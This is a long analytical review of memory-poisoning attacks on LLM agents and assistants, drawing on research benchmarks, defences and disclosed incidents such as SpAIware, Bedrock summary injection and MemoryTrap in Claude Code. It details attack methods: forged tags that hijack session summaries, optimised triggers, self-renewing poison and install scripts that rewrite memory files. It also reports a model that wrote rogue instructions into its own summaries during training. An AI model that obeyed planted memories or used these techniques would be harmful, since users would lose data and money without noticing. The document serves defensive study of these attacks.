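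*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) re-tested MINJA with honest records about the victim already in memory. The test used one pair of patients, one question and 50 wordings of the note, and the agent retrieved the three nearest records by edit distance. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. When the memory started with six honest records, two of them about the victim, success fell to 6.67% for GPT-4o-mini and to zero for Llama.

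Doubling the attack questions from two to four made no significant difference. Retrieving ten records instead of three raised the attack's success rate to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% for Llama. The memory held six honest records and four planted ones, so GPT-4o-mini seems to have had the entire memory in context and still gave the right patient's data most of the time. Honest records therefore seem to protect the agent in two ways, by competing with planted records for retrieval and by showing the model a correct pattern to copy.

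However, the attack in this re-test was weaker than the original. As Sunil and colleagues describe it, every attack question still carried a note naming the other patient, and the first question without a note was the victim's. The memory therefore never held the clean record that shortening is supposed to produce. Under edit distance, a leftover note makes a poisoned record a much worse match for the victim's question. The result shows that a few honest records can defeat this incomplete attack, but not how well they would hold up against the full one.

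Sunil and colleagues expect a real system with millions of records to be even harder to poison. But that depends on what the records are about, because an attacker could target a newly admitted patient whom nobody has asked about yet.

### Filters and trust scores

Dong and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could spot the attack questions. Given an instruction written for the hospital attack, it caught 131 of 135 in the patient test and 130 of 135 in the medication test, but none of the 225 in the shopping and exam tests. Given a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 shopping attacks, 29 of 90 exam attacks and about nine in ten hospital attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions in the patient test.

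They take this as a basic limit of such filters. A hospital could be more hopeful, since it needs to protect only its own agent, and the general instruction raised 3 false alarms in 50 on the medication data. But Dong and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the specific instruction raised, and an attacker who knew of it could make the same claim in other words. The filter also has to catch the attack early, because by the end of the shortening there is nothing left in the question to detect.

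Sunil and colleagues defend the memory itself. Their method gives each candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1, based on checks of the generated code and its relevance to the question, and on checks for known phrases used to redirect patients. Only entries with high scores enter memory. Scores decline as entries age, and entries that fall below a threshold are no longer retrieved.

The defence faced 101 poisoned questions. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, it rejected all 23 entries that reached it, including harmless ones, and the memory stayed empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of them poisoned. Every accepted entry had a perfect score, so a retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them. The defence failed here even though part of the score came from comparing the agent's answers with the dataset's correct ones, a check it couldn't make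 in a hospital.

Lowering trust in records as they age is a doubtful defence against this attacker. Dong and colleagues point out that the attacker can plant records just before the victim's question. The honest records would then be older and would lose trust first.

Another proposed defence, A-MemGuard, looks for a consensus among retrieved memories and treats any that deviate from it as suspect. Torres and colleagues object that this can't work for bare facts, such as a supplier's address, because there are no lines of reasoning to compare. It is also of little use when most of the retrieved records are planted. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of memory poisoning, found that existing defences against prompt injection protect only partly against it.

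Sunil and colleagues' suggestion for future work looks more promising than their scores. They propose checking any redirection of a patient's data against a database that the agent can't change. A hospital already knows whether it has merged two patients' files, so the agent never needs to rely on a user's claim that it has. The shopping attack relied on a claim that a product was out of stock, which the agent could also have looked up. This approach can't check claims that only a user can confirm, such as a personal preference.

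### Memory that filters and rewrites

MINJA works best when the agent stores its questions and reasoning in full. Many memory systems instead have a language model pick out the facts worth keeping and reword them. Wang and colleagues tested three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, alongside plain storage. They tested each with a personal, a medical and a financial assistant, starting with 2,000 honest entries in memory. The table gives the range of attack success across the three assistants.

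| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | Wang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

Rewriting breaks the older attacks. AgentPoison's trigger is unrelated in meaning to the harmful content, so the extracting model may drop the trigger as noise or store the two as separate facts. It may also reword the trigger, which then no longer matches. Rewriting also removes parts of MINJA's chain of reasoning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MINJA, because Wang and colleagues plant a single entry by default, while Dong and colleagues used 10 to 15 attack questions for each pair.

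The paper's own attack is designed to survive the rewriting. The attacker puts the trigger and the harmful content into one sentence in which each depends on the other, so the extracting model keeps them together as one fact. Without this link, the attack on Mem0 failed completely. The trigger also resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because models tend to leave names unchanged when they reword text.

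The attacker then adjusts the trigger so that retrieval finds the entry when it should and not otherwise. Let E_i be the embedding of the i-th text containing the trigger, μ the average of these embeddings, and c_n the centre of the n-th cluster of ordinary texts. The search tries to make two averages small:

concentration: the mean of ‖E_i − μ‖²

isolation: the mean of max(0, δ − ‖E_i − c_n‖)

The first is small when all texts with the trigger lie close together. The second reaches zero when each of these texts is at least a distance δ from every cluster of ordinary texts. With both, one planted entry remained easy to retrieve as the number of unpoisoned entries in the memory grew from 1,000 to 7,000.

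Defences that disrupt clumsily worded triggers did little against Wang and colleagues' attack. Rewording both the memory entries and the users' questions stopped AgentPoison entirely, but this attack still succeeded 77–89% of the time. A filter that rejects unnatural-sounding text cut its success rate to 40% at the strictest setting, but the agent then answered only 71% of honest questions correctly.

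These rates, like AgentPoison's, apply only to questions that contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the trigger in a web page or document that the user asks the agent to read, or choose one that suits the user's habits. Their tests supply the trigger directly, so they don't measure how often a victim would encounter it. MINJA avoids this problem because any question about a patient already contains the patient's number.

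They also attacked Hermes Agent, a working open-source assistant with long-term memory. Through the normal chat window, they presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference, then opened a new session and asked medical questions with the trigger. The attack succeeded 96% of the time when Hermes ran on GPT-4o, 71% on the newer GPT-5.4 and 12% on Claude Opus 4.6.

In an earlier test, in which a separate memory system did the writing and the model only answered questions, the same Claude model followed the poison 88% of the time. Hermes lets the model decide what to store, and Claude stored the poison in only 20% of attempts. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may protect an agent better when it writes to memory than when it reads from it. The comparison is rough because the two tests also differ in other ways. But the Hermes results alone suggest the same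 conclusion. The attack succeeded in 12% of attempts, so the poison still worked more than half the time once it was in memory.

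## What one poisoned document does in later sessions

MINJA's attacker sends the agent a series of queries, and AgentPoison's attacker needs a trigger to appear in someone else's question. An outsider who emails Dana can send one message and wait. Her assistant reads it once, and what happens next depends on the memory system, the model and the tasks Dana sets. MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures this situation, in which poison enters through a single tool result and the attacker does nothing more.

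### From one session to twenty

Before a planted sentence can do harm, the memory system has to write it, a later session has to retrieve it, and the model has to act on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that writing succeeds with probability 0.8. Each later session on a relevant topic retrieves the poison with probability 0.25, and the model obeys what it has retrieved with probability 0.3. The risk in one session is then

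0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.06

Out of 100 such attempts, 20 would fail at writing, 60 at retrieval, and 14 because the model ignored the poison. Six would succeed.

Over twenty relevant sessions, retrieval and obedience get twenty chances, but writing happens only once. The 0.8 therefore stays outside the repeated part:

0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.3)²⁰) ≈ 0.63

The risk has risen from 6% to 63%. It can never exceed 80%, no matter how many sessions follow, because in a fifth of cases memory holds nothing to retrieve.

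The formula assumes independence: once the poison is in memory, the outcome of one session doesn't change the odds in the next. Suppose instead that in 7.5% of the cases where the system writes the poison, it is stored somewhere the agent always reads and obeys, and in the rest the agent never retrieves it. The risk in one session is still 6%, and so is the risk over twenty sessions, but each victim suffers the harm twenty times. Under either assumption, twenty sessions contain 1.2 harmful ones on average, so independence affects only how many users the harm is spread across.

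### How MemoryDojo follows the poison

Yang and colleagues join existing test tasks into sequences they call trajectories. The tasks come from four domains: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each task is one session, and only memory and the state of the simulated accounts carry over to the next. Of the 155 trajectories, 93 stay in one domain and last 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix all four domains and last up to 60 sessions. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed tasks but start with memory built up from about 48 harmless conversations.

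In each domain, the attacker wants the agent to do one thing, such as transfer ten dollars to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel. The poison is an instruction to do this, placed in a tool result, normally in the first session. The main tests use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems. Yang and colleagues repeat some of these tests with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

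The benchmark's main measures follow the poison through memory and into the agent's behaviour:

- The insertion rate is the share of runs in which memory holds some trace of the poison after the session that read it. An exact copy, a rewording or a mere fragment all count, so a high insertion rate doesn't mean that a usable instruction survived.
- The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which at least one poisoned entry enters the context window.
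- Behavioural reach per run is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's objective in at least one later session.
- Behavioural reach per task is the share of all later sessions in which it does so.

Both kinds of reach leave out the session in which the agent first read the poison, so they capture only what memory carried forward. Reach per task is also a product:

reach per task = retrieval rate × obedience rate

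The obedience rate here is the share of sessions in which the agent carries out the attacker's objective, counting only sessions where it retrieved the poison. There is no separate term for writing the poison to memory, because a run that never stored it counts as a run of failed retrievals.

### Why the memory systems differ

The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on single-domain trajectories, before anyone tuned the poison to the memory system.

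| Memory system | What it returns to the agent | Insertion | Retrieval | Obedience | Reach per task | Reach per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Session notes and linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | Facts and the sessions they came from | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | Core memory and search results | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
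| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | Relations between people and things | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Four of the systems stored a trace of the poison almost every time, and the agent obeyed it at nearly the same rate with those four. The difference between them comes from retrieval. A-MEM saves each session as a note that can keep much of the original text, and a search returns both matching notes and their neighbours. Memora extracts facts but links each one to its source session. In one run, the search missed the poisoned session, but a harmless fact linked to that session brought it into the context window.

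Graphiti also stores whole sessions but returns only short statements about how things are related. In one banking run, its store contained the poison word for word, but the statements it returned did not include it. Mem0 stores only extracted facts, and in about four out of ten runs those facts contained no trace of the poison.

Letta works differently because it adds a block of core memory to every session, whatever the search finds. Poison that gets into this block appears in every later session, and otherwise it appears only when the search retrieves it. The results are close to the all-or-nothing case. If attacks on Letta had succeeded independently on 15.3% of later tasks, about 65% of the runs would have had at least one success, given their lengths, but only 16.7% did. For a system like this, the twenty-session formula greatly overstates how many users an attack affects and understates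 how often it harms each affected user.

The comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of their designs. For example, A-MEM returns at most five notes, while Mem0 returns up to twenty facts. The model also affects the results. Letta running on GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the poison in every later session, but the agent obeyed it only 15% of the time. On GPT-5.6 Luna, Letta retrieved the same poison in 72% of sessions, and the agent obeyed it 64% of the time.

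### Better wording, other domains and fuller memories

An attacker who knows which memory system the victim uses can test and refine the poison before the attack. Yang and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the poison over several rounds. It tried each version on separate practice tasks and received feedback on whether the attack had failed at writing, retrieval or obedience. The final versions raised reach per task by about 2 percentage points for Graphiti and 31 for Letta, with the other systems in between. For Letta and A-MEM, most of the gain came from obedience, since retrieval rose only slightly.

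Rehearsal also made some of the poison harder to notice at first. With Mem0, before optimisation, 21.0% of runs had the agent carry out the objective in the same session in which it read the poison. After optimisation, that figure fell to 9.7%, while reach per task in later sessions rose from 7.9% to 21.0%. A security test limited to the first session would therefore have made the optimised poison look safer when it was in fact more dangerous.

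The next table shows reach per task on the longer trajectories that mix domains.

| Memory system | Tasks in the poison's domain | Tasks in other domains | All tasks | All tasks, after a long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 22.3% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 24.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 38.1% | 6.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 17.6% | 2.7% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 10.9% | 0% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

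Poisoned memories do less harm in tasks outside their domain, mainly because the agent is less likely to obey them. A-MEM still retrieved the poison in 66% of these tasks, compared with 82% of tasks inside the domain, but the agent's obedience rate fell from 27% to 5%. For example, an instruction about payments was often retrieved while the agent was comparing rental cars, but the agent usually didn't follow it.

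A long history makes the agent less likely to retrieve the poison. For A-MEM, it cut the retrieval rate from 70% to 38%, because more harmless entries competed to be retrieved, but it barely changed how often the agent obeyed the poison once retrieved. For Letta, the rate at which the poison reached later sessions fell to zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core block, so the poison seldom got in.

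Low rates per task still add up over many tasks. With Memora, the agent followed the poisoned instructions in only 5.3% of later tasks after a long history, but in 45% of runs it did so at least once. The runs had about 21 later tasks on average, a number an office assistant could reach within days.

### Copies, and poison that renews itself

MemoryDojo also records which memory entry the poison came from. Persistence means a later session retrieved an entry from the original write. Propagation means it retrieved a newer entry containing the poison, or an older, harmless entry that the system had since rewritten to include it.

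The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session, so the agent doesn't create a new copy of the poison just by reading it. It does create one when it acts on the poison or repeats it. If Dana's assistant sends the timber order to the false address, the record of that session also contains the address, with nothing to connect it to the stranger's email.

Depending on the memory system, 18% to 40% of sessions that retrieved the original wording retrieved at least one such copy. For the optimised wording, the range was 37% to 63%. As in Narajala and Narayan's belief loop, deleting only the original entries would leave the copies in place. Yang and colleagues add that the model may treat several poisoned entries together as an established practice. Propagation and obedience rose together, but better wording could have caused both.

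*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that renews itself. One of the test agents browses the web and keeps only its most recent history, so ordinary poison disappears once newer text pushes it out. The paper's poison tells the agent to revisit the attacker's page before each action. Every visit puts a fresh copy into the history, and the poison was still there after more than twenty rounds. The agent must be able to reach the page each time, so a defender could stop the renewal by blocking the address.

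The result for agents that search a larger memory is weaker evidence that a single document is dangerous, because Yang, He and colleagues exposed the agent to poisoned pages in 300 baited tasks, which left about 240 copies in memory. Torres and colleagues object that simple removal of duplicates would defeat this attack. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when memory kept the raw history, but between 3% and 15% of the time when a model first condensed the history into lessons or reflections.

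### The false change of address

GhostWriter, the attack by Torres and colleagues, comes closest to Dana's situation. They gave five memory agents a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar entries, then delivered one malicious email or invitation in each of 16 scenarios. Afterwards a user made an ordinary request that the attacker had planned for, such as an email to a certain client. The agents stored the malicious content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time, averaged over four models.

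The 60% is much higher than reach per task in MemoryDojo because Torres and colleagues tested only the request that the poison was written to match, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task. The GhostWriter figure is closer to Dana's risk on the day she orders timber from Northgate, and the MemoryDojo figure is a better guide to her risk on all other days.

GhostWriter's emails can be hard to recognise because they don't have to contain a command. Torres and colleagues wrote one set of emails that gave commands and another that politely stated false facts. When asked to look for prompt injection, ChatGPT caught 85% of the emails with commands but only 6% of those with false facts. A filter trained to detect prompt injection caught no emails from either set.

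Their own defence, AM-Sentry, judges an entry before the agent stores it and can judge it again at retrieval. In the middle of its three storage policies, a model scores the entry's usefulness, reliability, type and origin from 0 to 1, and ordinary code combines the scores:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The agent stores an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, contact information has a type score of only 0.1, and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. Northgate's false address would therefore have a vulnerability of 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, far below the limit. If the model also considered the address essential for future tasks, its usefulness would be at least 0.6, and the assistant would store it. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition,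 and the false entry most useful to an attacker in their own example is scored as nearly harmless. In their tests with Gemini, this policy still let in 70–84% of the attacks.

Under the strictest policy, a model rejects any entry it judges could change the agent's behaviour, and a second model then checks whether the entry manipulated the first. This policy let in 15% of attacks on average with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama model, which handled the detailed format badly. Adding the check at retrieval, which drops commands and unverifiable claims from untrusted senders, cut the whole attack's success rate to below 12%, or 20% with Llama. The agents' answers about the simulated week lost little accuracy, although Llama also blocked many legitimate memories. Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

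### Measuring writing, retrieval and use together

High success rates for writing to memory and for retrieval can't simply be multiplied when they come from separate experiments, because the two steps interfere with each other. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this interference in tests of four earlier attacks. When an attacker reworded the poison to match future questions, the share that survived being written to memory fell from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory system's own rewording then removed some of the added cues, and retrieval fell from 93.1% to 77.9%.

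Their attack, PipePoison, works on whichever step currently causes the most failures. If w, r and u are the scores for writing, retrieval and use, each from 0 to 1, it compares three losses:

writing: 1 − w

retrieval: w(1 − r)

use: wr(1 − u)

In the invented example, these are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.14, matching the failures counted above, so the attacker would work on retrieval first. The attacker runs all of this on private copies of common agent software and never queries the victim.

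Zang and colleagues tested the result on twelve combinations of agent and memory software, each holding 1,000 harmless memories that included the correct answers. On average, the attacker's aim survived being written to memory in 76.1% of cases and the agent acted on it in 73.4%, so the poison nearly always worked once it was written. In MemoryDojo, agents almost always wrote the poison to memory but obeyed it much less often. This is partly because MemoryDojo counts fragments as written, while Zang and colleagues require the attacker's aim to survive. They also asked only questions on the poison's topic.

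They re-tested GhostWriter on the same systems, and it worked 32.0% of the time, about half the rate Torres and colleagues found. The attack from *Zombie Agents* worked 18.7% of the time. An attack's success rate depends a good deal on the test system, and new attacks tend to succeed most often in their inventors' own experiments.

Zang and colleagues also tried eight defences against PipePoison, which succeeded 67–73% of the time without them in the settings tested. Merging contradictory memories worked best, reducing the success rate to 41–48%. Labelling entries that came from tools as untrusted reduced it to 51–56%. The agent still retrieved the labelled entries but was less likely to use them. In a separate test, returning one memory instead of five cut the rate to 34–39%, though the agent would also lose four memories that might have been useful.

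Over many sessions, a defence that acts when memory is written has an advantage over one that acts later. In the invented example, halving the chance that the poison is written to memory lowers the twenty-session risk from 63% to 32%. Halving the chance that the agent retrieves the poison, or the chance that it obeys it, lowers the risk only to 43%, because each session is another chance for the agent to do both.

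### From simulated tasks to a working office

All these experiments begin after the agent has opened the poisoned document. A real firm would first need to estimate how often that happens. If one assistant in 200 reads a poisoned web page, the 63% in the example falls to about 0.3% across all assistants. Email is different because the attacker chooses who receives it and can send it again.

Insertion rates are also hard to apply to other agents. MemoryDojo automatically passes the record of every session to the memory system. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, studied Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep instructions and notes in ordinary files. In early trials, the researchers found it difficult to get the agents to overwrite these files using untrusted text, so they planted the poison directly in the files, where it could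 influence both current and later sessions. These trials were exploratory and produced no success rate, but they suggest that an agent which treats its memory files as privileged may be much harder to poison than one that saves everything.

The simulations also have no user like Dana, who might notice a strange payment or a missing order and clear the assistant's memory. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that she would notice quickly. In one case, an imported note changes who receives expense reimbursements, and a later session produces a complete and tidy expense summary with the wrong recipient. Across four combinations of agent and model, a stored rule from outside content redirected 59–76% of the later tasks it applied to. In 56% of these tasks on average, the agent followed the rule, finished the job and behaved normally throughout.

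Those figures cover only cases in which the agent had already stored the rule, and the task in the first session explicitly asked it to adopt a working convention. The judge of normal behaviour was also reviewing a record of the run, not depending on its results. Some attacks will eventually be noticed through their effects, as when a supplier telephones about an order that never arrived, but a hotel recommendation that serves the attacker may never give anyone a reason to check.

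## Memory poisoning found in commercial products

Security researchers have poisoned the memory of commercial assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, and dozens of companies have tried to plant advertising in assistants' memories. Each researcher demonstration shows that an attack can work on one version of a product, and the companies' attempts show that some people want to use such attacks. None of this is evidence that a user was harmed, and the researchers who disclosed the attacks do not name anyone who was.

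### False memories in ChatGPT

Johann Rehberger, who publishes security research on the blog Embrace the Red, tested ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it in 2024. ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool, and a user can trigger the call by asking ChatGPT to remember something. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT* describes how other people's text could trigger the same call. Rehberger wrote instructions in a Google document and referred to it in a chat. ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a memory and used it in later chats. Instructions in an uploaded image also worked. He could create dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones.

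Planting memories through web pages was harder. ChatGPT read Rehberger's page but at first refused to call the memory tool. In further tests, when the page also asked for a picture, ChatGPT sometimes drew it and saved the memory too. This showed that OpenAI had not blocked tool calls in every chat containing untrusted text, as Rehberger had wondered. Such a block would have been a limit in ordinary code, of the kind David C recommends. Rehberger concluded that the protection probably depended on a language model's judgement.

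He reported the false memories in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue", not a security vulnerability. In June he sent a more damaging demonstration, which Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains. Opening a web page once was enough to plant a standing instruction in ChatGPT's memory. In every later chat, ChatGPT then added an invisible image to its answers, with the conversation in the image's web address. When the app loaded the image, it sent the conversation to the attacker's server.

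OpenAI had known since April 2023 that images could be used to send data out of ChatGPT. In December 2023 it added a check on whether an address was safe to load, but only in the web version. The iPhone app stayed vulnerable, and the new macOS and Android apps had the same flaw. In September 2024 OpenAI fixed the macOS app so that images could no longer send data out, but a web page or document could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

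Other researchers later exploited this. By December 2024, when the security company Tenable first contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT was passing web pages to a separate model, SearchGPT, which couldn't see the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes a page that got SearchGPT to include instructions in its answer. ChatGPT read the answer and followed the instructions, so the attacker could plant and extract memories. Tenable's advisory lists no deployed solution. In *ZombieAgent*, a demonstration by the security company Radware, a shared file planted a memory that made ChatGPT leak sensitive data before it answered each question. Blocking one way of extracting data doesn't stop attackers from looking for another while they can still write to memory.

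### Summaries as a way into memory

Some products write to memory without a tool call from the model. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can have a model summarise each session when it ends. The service then adds the summary to the system instructions of later sessions for up to 365 days. *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes an attack on this process. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the paper in October 2025.

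The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon's default prompts and gave each user a separate memory. An attacker persuades a user to have the assistant read a web page that contains hidden text. When the session ends, the summarising model receives the whole conversation, including the page, between an opening and a closing tag. The hidden text contains a forged closing tag, so the instructions after it appear to come from the developer. It then adds a forged opening tag and an invented exchange that repeats the instructions. The model copied the instructions into the summary under a made-up heading. Amazon's default template may have helped the attack, because it tells the model never to forget any detail of the conversation.

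The assistant behaved normally during that first session because the hidden text targeted only the summary. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and silently sent the details to the attacker's server. Giving each user a separate memory didn't help, because the assistant wrote the poisoned summary during the victim's own session.

Unit 42 showed that the attack can work but gave no success rate. Its researchers tested the attack without Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter. Amazon replied that the filter's policy against prompt attacks provides effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this particular attack, but it reports no test with them switched on. Such a filter may not stop every version of the attack, since a similar one missed all of Torres and colleagues' emails.

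Compaction has a similar weakness during a session. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) documents a defect in the program that runs a coding agent. To request a summary, the program pastes the whole conversation into one text, with markers showing who wrote each part. It doesn't neutralise markers that appear in tool output, so a file from a stranger can contain a passage labelled as the user's. The paper calls the fix straightforward, but the fix removes only the false label. The stranger's sentence can still reach a summary that doesn't record who said what.

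*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested whether planted text survives Claude Code's default summary prompt, with up to 64 harmless blocks before or after the poisoned item. With that prompt, 262 summaries kept an identifier from the attacker's instructions. The tests were constructed, so they show that planted text can survive compaction but don't measure how often it does for real users.

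Some evidence on whether an agent obeys its own summary comes from a case without an attacker. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had occasionally written rogue instructions into its own summaries during training. *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, a second-hand account by the consultancy Convective, describes three of these summaries. After compaction, the model ignored an invented persona and an order to disregard its developer. But it followed an instruction to use no more than 30 words and no tools, and gave a short refusal to a medical research task. OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare and linked it partly to a bug. Three examples can't establish a pattern, but a filter that looks for blatant commands would have missed the only summary of the three that did damage, while catching the two harmless ones.

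Convective's remedy is to let summaries include facts but never rules, and to reload the real instructions after each compaction. This would have dealt with the 30-word limit, but it wouldn't protect Dana from the false Northgate address, which the assistant would take for a fact.

### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Claude Code keeps notes about a project in a file called MEMORY.md. In the version Cisco tested, the program loaded the first 200 lines into the system prompt, where the model treated them as the user's standing rules. Gadgil and colleagues had found it hard to get coding agents to overwrite such files by showing them untrusted text. MemoryTrap, the attack Cisco disclosed in 2026, uses a script to change the files directly, so it doesn't need the model to write anything.

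A developer downloads a stranger's project and asks Claude Code to set it up. Claude Code offers to install the software packages that the project needs, and the developer approves. Package installers can run a script automatically during installation, which attackers have long used to spread malicious code. Here the script runs with the developer's permissions and makes three changes:

- It overwrites the memory file of every project on the machine.
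- It edits Claude Code's global settings so that a command runs before every prompt and adds its output to the context window.
- It edits the terminal's settings so that Claude Code starts with automatic memory switched on, even if the developer had turned it off.

Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a set phrase, and Claude Code complied each time. The researchers then planted bad security advice written as project requirements. When they asked where to store an API key, the agent recommended putting it in a source file saved to the project's shared history. It advised against the usual safer methods and gave no warning. This result comes from a single published conversation, which doesn't show how often the agent would give such advice.

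The poison affected every project on the machine, in every later session and after restarts. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes the same reach, but it isn't independent confirmation because its author took part in Cisco's research. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler goes further, saying that a poisoned memory can spread to other users' chats and to subagents, which are helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task. This is plausible wherever agents share memory, but Cisco's disclosure includes no test in which MemoryTrap reached a second user or a subagent.

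Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, so they no longer have the same authority over the model. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem. Neither Cisco nor OWASP mentions a change to the command that runs before each prompt.

Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, including any script running under that user's account, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This trust boundary doesn't separate the agent's memory from a stranger's package once the user installs it. There is a good argument for this position, because a script with the user's permissions could steal the developer's files without touching the agent's memory. But a developer who approves a package for one project hasn't agreed to new rules for all the others, and deleting the project wouldn't remove those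 rules, because the script has copied them elsewhere.

### Advertising planted through links

The best evidence that outsiders try to poison the memory of real users' assistants comes from Microsoft (2026), whose Defender researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products.

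Websites typically put such a link behind a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking the button opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included a paragraph of marketing copy. Website owners don't need to write any of this themselves, because free software generates the buttons. Its promoters describe it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

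These links bypass a defence that helps against hidden text in documents, which is to distinguish the user's instructions from outside content. Microsoft says its assistants do this. But a pre-filled prompt arrives in the user's own message box, so an assistant that judges text by where it arrived would attribute the link's text to the user. If Dana had clicked such a link on a supplier's site, the provenance record would name her as the author.

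Microsoft didn't measure the prompts' effects. The figure of 50 counts different wordings, not emails or victims, and Microsoft gives no number of clicks, altered memories or changed recommendations. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot. Its examples of a finance chief who signs a bad contract and a business that loses its reserves are hypothetical. The count could also be too low, because the researchers looked at links in email and many of the buttons are on web pages.

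Microsoft published search queries that its customers can use to find these links and see who clicked them. The queries look for words such as "remember", "future" and "cite", so they would also flag a harmless link that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to cite its sources. They could miss a link that only states a false fact.

So far, memory poisoning in commercial products looks more like aggressive marketing than crime. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says attackers don't yet use the technique broadly. Microsoft's findings fit this. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* notes that it has worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but those were demonstrations. Criminals may also have easier options, since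 anyone who can run MemoryTrap's script, for example, can already steal passwords.

Still, the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none. If Dana's timber order went astray, she would probably blame a typing error before searching her assistant's memory for a stranger's email. Microsoft's search would have missed that email because it contained no link to an assistant. Kasabji's view therefore reasonably describes what defenders have noticed by late 2026, but it is a less reliable guide to what has happened.

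### Forcepoint's risk score

Forcepoint, which sells security products for AI agents, proposes checking each memory before the agent stores it. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a risk score based on where the memory came from, how it is worded and whether it contradicts an existing one. An internal wiki counts as low risk and an unknown web page as high risk. A phrase such as "from now on" adds 30 points, as does a contact or web domain new to the organisation. A contradiction adds 40, and a change to a sensitive category, such as payment instructions or supplier details, adds 20. The program can reject a risky memory, quarantine it, label it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it.

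Suppose that Dana's assistant already had Northgate's old address when the stranger's message arrived. The message says "from now on" (30), gives an unfamiliar address (30), contradicts the old one (40) and changes supplier details (20):

30 + 30 + 40 + 20 = 120

Forcepoint's example of a high-risk memory scores 70, so the assistant would stop and ask Dana. This is a much better result than that of AM-Sentry, which rated the same false address as nearly harmless. However, a genuine message from Northgate with the same wording would also score 120. Dana can see from the score that the change needs checking, but she would still have to telephone Northgate on a number she already had.

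Forcepoint's proof of concept, published in August 2026, offers little evidence that the score works. It is a short Python program with no language model, in which fixed rules extract phrases from one invented travel page. One version of the simulated agent repeats the false travel provider, and the other scores the memory and refuses to use it. Faizan describes the program as a simplified concept and reports no error rates for missed attacks or false alarms. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* nevertheless presented it as new research showing that poisoning can deceive agents.

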